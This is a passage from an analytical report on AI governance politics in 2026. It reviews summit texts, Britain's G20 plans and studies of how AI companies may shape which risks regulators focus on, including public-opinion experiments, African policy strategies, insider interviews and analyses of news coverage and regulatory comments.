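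Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call mentions discrimination, privacy or disinformation. Critics of the focus on catastrophe would expect this, but the governments in New Delhi had not mentioned these issues either, so catastrophic risk did not displace them from the summit texts. The present harm that got attention in 2026, at both Evian and Geneva, was harm to children.

### Plans for 2027

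Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said it would use the year to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so the Compact could delay binding rules at home. Because the G20 includes the United States and China, it is a better place than Paris to bind the main developers' governments, though strict terms are harder to agree there.

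On 23 November Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, falls about halfway to that deadline. The Stack reports that UN leaders may use it to start discussing a treaty, which would bind only the countries that ratified it.

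## What studies say about company influence on the choice of risks

The dates and wording of declarations and laws show which risks governments took up, but rarely who persuaded them. To study that question, researchers have interviewed policy insiders, counted company tactics reported in news stories, run experiments on the public and analysed comments sent to regulators. Each study covers one part of the path from a company's pitch through a forum and into a law, and none follows a single risk all the way. People on both sides of the debate have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions than the methods support.

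### The distraction argument

Critics soon complained that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* disputes their editorial. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned policymakers not to let them distract from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

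Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that follows automated decision-making in Europe, argued in April 2026 that AI companies benefited from warning that their own products might wipe out civilisation. In early 2023, he writes, politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the EU was negotiating an AI Act that threatened the companies' profits. Executives then began to issue these warnings, which made current harms look small and let the companies present themselves as the only people able to control what they had built. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on a plan. He thinks they saw that the story worked, and that politicians and journalists found it easier to relate to than statistical bias.

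His historical evidence is mixed. He claims that government papers used to leave the collapse of society out of their lists of AI risks, citing American documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act supports this claim, since it did not cover systems that escape human control. The White House report of October 2016 is a counterexample, because it discussed the danger of extinction before setting it aside.

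Nobody could have invented the extinction story in 2016 to derail a law that the Commission did not propose until 2021. Executives may still have revived it at a convenient moment. But AI systems also became far more capable between 2016 and 2023, which gave officials a reason other than company influence to take the warning more seriously the second time.

Kayser-Bril also accuses executives of duplicity, because none of those who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause then paused their own work. That is a fair criticism of Elon Musk, who launched xAI the same year, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the letter. He adds that Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in a September 2023 speech and pushed to water down the AI Act a few months later. But legislators agreed on new duties for the largest developers that December, and the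 Commission did not propose delaying the high-risk rules until more than two years after the speech.

The rest of the argument depends on the testable claim that people who hear more about extinction care less about bias or lost jobs.

### Experiments on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five short news items about AI's existential dangers, another five about its present harms, and a third five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes,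 how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The table shows how far the stories about existential danger moved the average rating. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
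| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the figures for present harms suggests that the warnings distracted people. In the second experiment, participants who had read about existential danger rated the impact of present harms about 0.4 points lower, but this result just missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. In the first experiment, the warnings made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms. Participants in every group of the third experiment also thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

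This is good evidence that alarming headlines do not stop readers from worrying about bias. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because they have limited time and money to divide between risks. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but an official who puts six of ten staff on biological weapons has four left for everything else. The British AI Security Institute could stop working on bias in 2025 without anyone there caring less about discrimination. The participants also read one set of headlines, while officials may hear from the same executives for years.

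*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* ignores these limits when it concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes says only that debate about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can hide documented harms. A survey of individuals cannot test that claim, because it is about institutions.

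Extinction may also be a poor subject for moving the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They concluded that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern about AI, and that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. But officials were the audience that mattered at the summits, and they may respond differently.

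### African governments and the missing risks

Comparing governments is a more direct way to test whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms. If it does, governments that hear less of it should pay more attention to discrimination or disinformation. African governments have little say in the forums. Only one African country takes part in the international network of AI safety institutes, according to *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of how African governments describe AI.

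Researchers read 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. They graded each country by hand. Every strategy strongly emphasised economic development. On safety, a category that included ethics and regulation as well as risk, they graded two of the 13 national strategies high (Morocco's and Nigeria's), five medium or medium-high, and six low.

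When the governments discussed risk, they nearly always meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity or lost jobs. They paid little attention to what Iluobe and Selvan call structural risks, such as the concentration of power in a few firms or states and advanced systems pursuing goals that conflict with human welfare. This would fit the idea that the forums put catastrophic risk on the agendas of the governments that dominate them. But Kenya and Nigeria had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, yet their policies barely mentioned it. The pattern may also arise because countries without frontier developers have less reason to write rules for frontier models.

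Strategies that left out catastrophic risk did not all pay more attention to present harms. Kenya's discusses job losses and the power of large platforms, and Nigeria's includes a formal way of assessing risks, but nearly half the strategies paid little attention to risks of any kind. In those countries, the hope of growth, not fear of extinction, limited caution, as the hope of growth also did in the New Delhi declaration.

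The grades depend on the researchers' judgement, and strategies often promise more than governments can deliver. Iluobe and Selvan also left out some material because of language barriers. They want African governments to pay more attention to long-term risks, partly because other countries are already writing the rules. Critics in poorer countries do not all agree. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, one contributor criticizes wealthy countries that stress extinction for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

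### Safety research as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, focus less on warnings of catastrophe than on the technical work that companies offer in response. They start from a 2003 paper by Wu, who argued that computer code can reduce what the law costs a business. A company can design its technology so that an existing rule is hard to apply, as file-sharing networks did with copyright. It can also try to change future rules, which for Wu mainly meant lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies also use safety techniques to change future rules.

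They give three examples. A company that releases its models openly can seek exemptions meant for open-source software. Companies that develop the tests for dangerous capabilities become the technical authority on the subject and can offer voluntary promises about what they will do if a test finds one. Companies that present alignment as an automatic process obscure the human labour involved and make it less clear who is liable when something goes wrong.

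Yew and Judge also quote companies that cited the immaturity of the science to argue against strict rules. During the debate on California's SB 1047 in 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the immaturity of AI testing "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023 OpenAI suggested that governments focus on developing tests that were still "nascent".

Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch thinks AI executives have dropped the tobacco companies' tactic of asking for more research, but these quotations show that they have also used it for future dangers. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that calls for more evidence before strict regulation come partly from researchers with undisclosed ties to industry.

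Amodei could also be right, since a law requiring everyone to use a bad test would do harm. Yew and Judge acknowledge that the techniques may work as advertised. Their paper is conceptual, and they do not measure how often legislators accepted such arguments. Later events only partly support their account. Voluntary safety frameworks did not prevent legislation, since the EU and California gave them legal force. But company practice shaped what the laws required, and California left out the promise to stop.

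### When a rule would cost money

The opposite argument, that companies play down catastrophic risk, starts from the difference between warning about a risk and being regulated for it. A chief executive loses nothing by telling a summit that AI could kill millions, and may even gain, because a dangerous product sounds powerful. A law that requires outside tests, or lets an official block a release, could delay a product worth billions. Companies will therefore welcome declarations and research on catastrophic risk but oppose each binding rule on it.

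Companies can do this without denying the danger. They can say that the science is too young, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, or that a different level of government should act, as OpenAI did over SB 1047. The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues often heard industry argue that strict rules would let China win and that the duty belongs to whoever uses the model. They also described attempts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its computing threshold. Both changes would have left fewer models subject to the strictest rules.

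The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* uses SB 1047 as its main example. The institute works mainly on present harms, so it has no special interest in drawing attention to catastrophic risks. It argues that industry had persuaded the US government to follow industry's lead on AI safety, and that large parts of the industry then fought "even this narrow regulatory intervention with all their might", although the bill covered only the most advanced models.

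Both arguments predict that executives will talk about catastrophe at summits, but they differ on which rules companies will oppose. If companies use catastrophe as a distraction, they should be willing to accept rules on it to escape rules on bias or privacy. If they only like to talk about it, they should resist both kinds of rule. OpenAI, Google and Meta's opposition to SB 1047 fits the second prediction, as does the European developers' lobbying against binding duties for general-purpose models.

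There is clearer evidence that companies resisted rules than that they played down the risk. Meta came closest to doing both, since one of its executives dismissed fears about AI as a "moral panic". OpenAI's chief executive signed the extinction statement before the company opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes to that bill and later endorsed its successor, SB 53. A company may also oppose a bill because it is badly drafted, or because it fears that competitors elsewhere would ignore it. Critics who infer a motive from who benefits face the same difficulty here as in the distraction argument.

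### What policy insiders reported

Because so much influence is private, Wei and colleagues asked people who see it up close. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, one with a group, mainly about US policy. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, to academics, and to people at think tanks, an advocacy group and a foundation. Four interviews were with experts at European or British organisations. They did not approach anyone who worked for a company building general-purpose models at the time. They showed interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

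Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. None of the agenda-setting examples that Wei and colleagues report is a warning about extinction. Interviewees described companies that held workshops for policymakers on which harms matter, or that published safety policies in the hope that regulators would adopt them. One AI ethics researcher said that the focus on systems that generate text and images let police, military and surveillance uses escape scrutiny. Companies also treated the diversity of people in generated pictures as the main test of ethics, although it is a small part of the problem.

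These accounts partly support the charge that companies draw attention away from present harms, but in these examples the distraction was a milder present harm or a race with China, not the end of the world. The interviewees mainly feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, which fits the opposite charge better. Only three discussed companies using regulation to shut out competitors, the motive in George Stigler's theory of capture. One of the three thought such barriers would make little difference when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

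Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI by early 2024, but there was also little policy to capture. The counts show how many interviewees believed that companies used a tactic, not whether it worked. Wei and colleagues found some interviewees through referrals and their own contacts, and the list of tactics may have prompted some answers. The interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they might have disagreed about which outcomes counted as capture.

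### What a hundred news stories contain

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for similar tactics in press coverage. They listed 27 ways companies influence or avoid rules, including lobbying, private meetings, sponsoring events and ignoring existing laws, and searched 100 articles for them. Seventy-five were Reuters stories from the months around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits, and the first of these periods also covered the final negotiations on the AI Act. The other 25 came from articles the researchers had shared with one another. The researchers found 249 instances of the tactics.

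Forty-nine of the articles also contained arguments justifying these tactics, and the arguments fall into 11 groups. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of all the articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15% and appeals to competitiveness in 12%. Others included the national interest and the claim that lawmakers do not understand the technology. None of the 11 groups is about extinction or catastrophe.

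This supports the charge that companies resist rules in general, including rules on catastrophic risk. If executives had often used extinction as an argument against rules on bias, we would expect some trace of it, because the first set of Reuters stories dates from the months around Bletchley. But the researchers were looking for arguments that favour companies over regulators, and a warning of extinction sounds like a reason for more regulation. They could easily have missed it, especially since it would work against rules on bias only indirectly, as a distraction.

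The total of 249 does not measure how much companies influenced policy. A news story can show that a company tried to influence an official, but rarely whether it succeeded. A failed public campaign may produce a dozen stories when a successful private conversation produces none. The results also depend heavily on which articles are chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that the researchers had collected but in 3% of those from Reuters, because the two sets were chosen differently.

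To measure how much the tactics affected policy, researchers would have to compare them with what governments then did, ideally across similar proposals that companies lobbied against to different degrees. Companies lobbied hard against the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and legislators adopted binding duties anyway. Researchers cannot tell from a count of articles whether those duties would have been stricter without the lobbying. Birhane and colleagues say that they make no causal claim.

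The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same tactics for 21 of the 100 articles and had no tactic in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which is a recognised method, but another team using the same list might have reached a different total.

### What companies tell regulators in writing

When US agencies plan a rule or want advice, they usually invite written comments and publish them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed very short comments and mass mailings, which left 2,664. They used AI models to identify the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

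Companies cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as companies did, and government bodies about twice as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate, while companies cited mostly websites.

This finding counts against the suspicion that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence nobody else can match, at least in public comments. It also fits badly with companies' calls for evidence-based policy, which Tran and colleagues see as a possible delaying tactic. But a company's most important evidence may be its own unpublished test results, which would not appear as citations. Some of Wei's interviewees complained that developers withhold such information. Companies can also leave formal arguments to their trade associations,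 which cited laws more than three times as often as the companies did.

The researchers do not know whether the comments changed any decision. They describe Alexander Love's earlier study of 854 federal rules, which found that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text in response. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying, testimony to Congress and the press.

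Tran and colleagues sorted the sources by type, not by subject, so their results do not support either charge. Sorting the same comments by subject would show whether companies write to regulators more about biological weapons or about discrimination, and whether they ask for stricter or looser rules on each. The agencies' questions would still influence the answers, but researchers could allow for that by comparing companies' comments with those from universities and campaign groups that responded to the same request.
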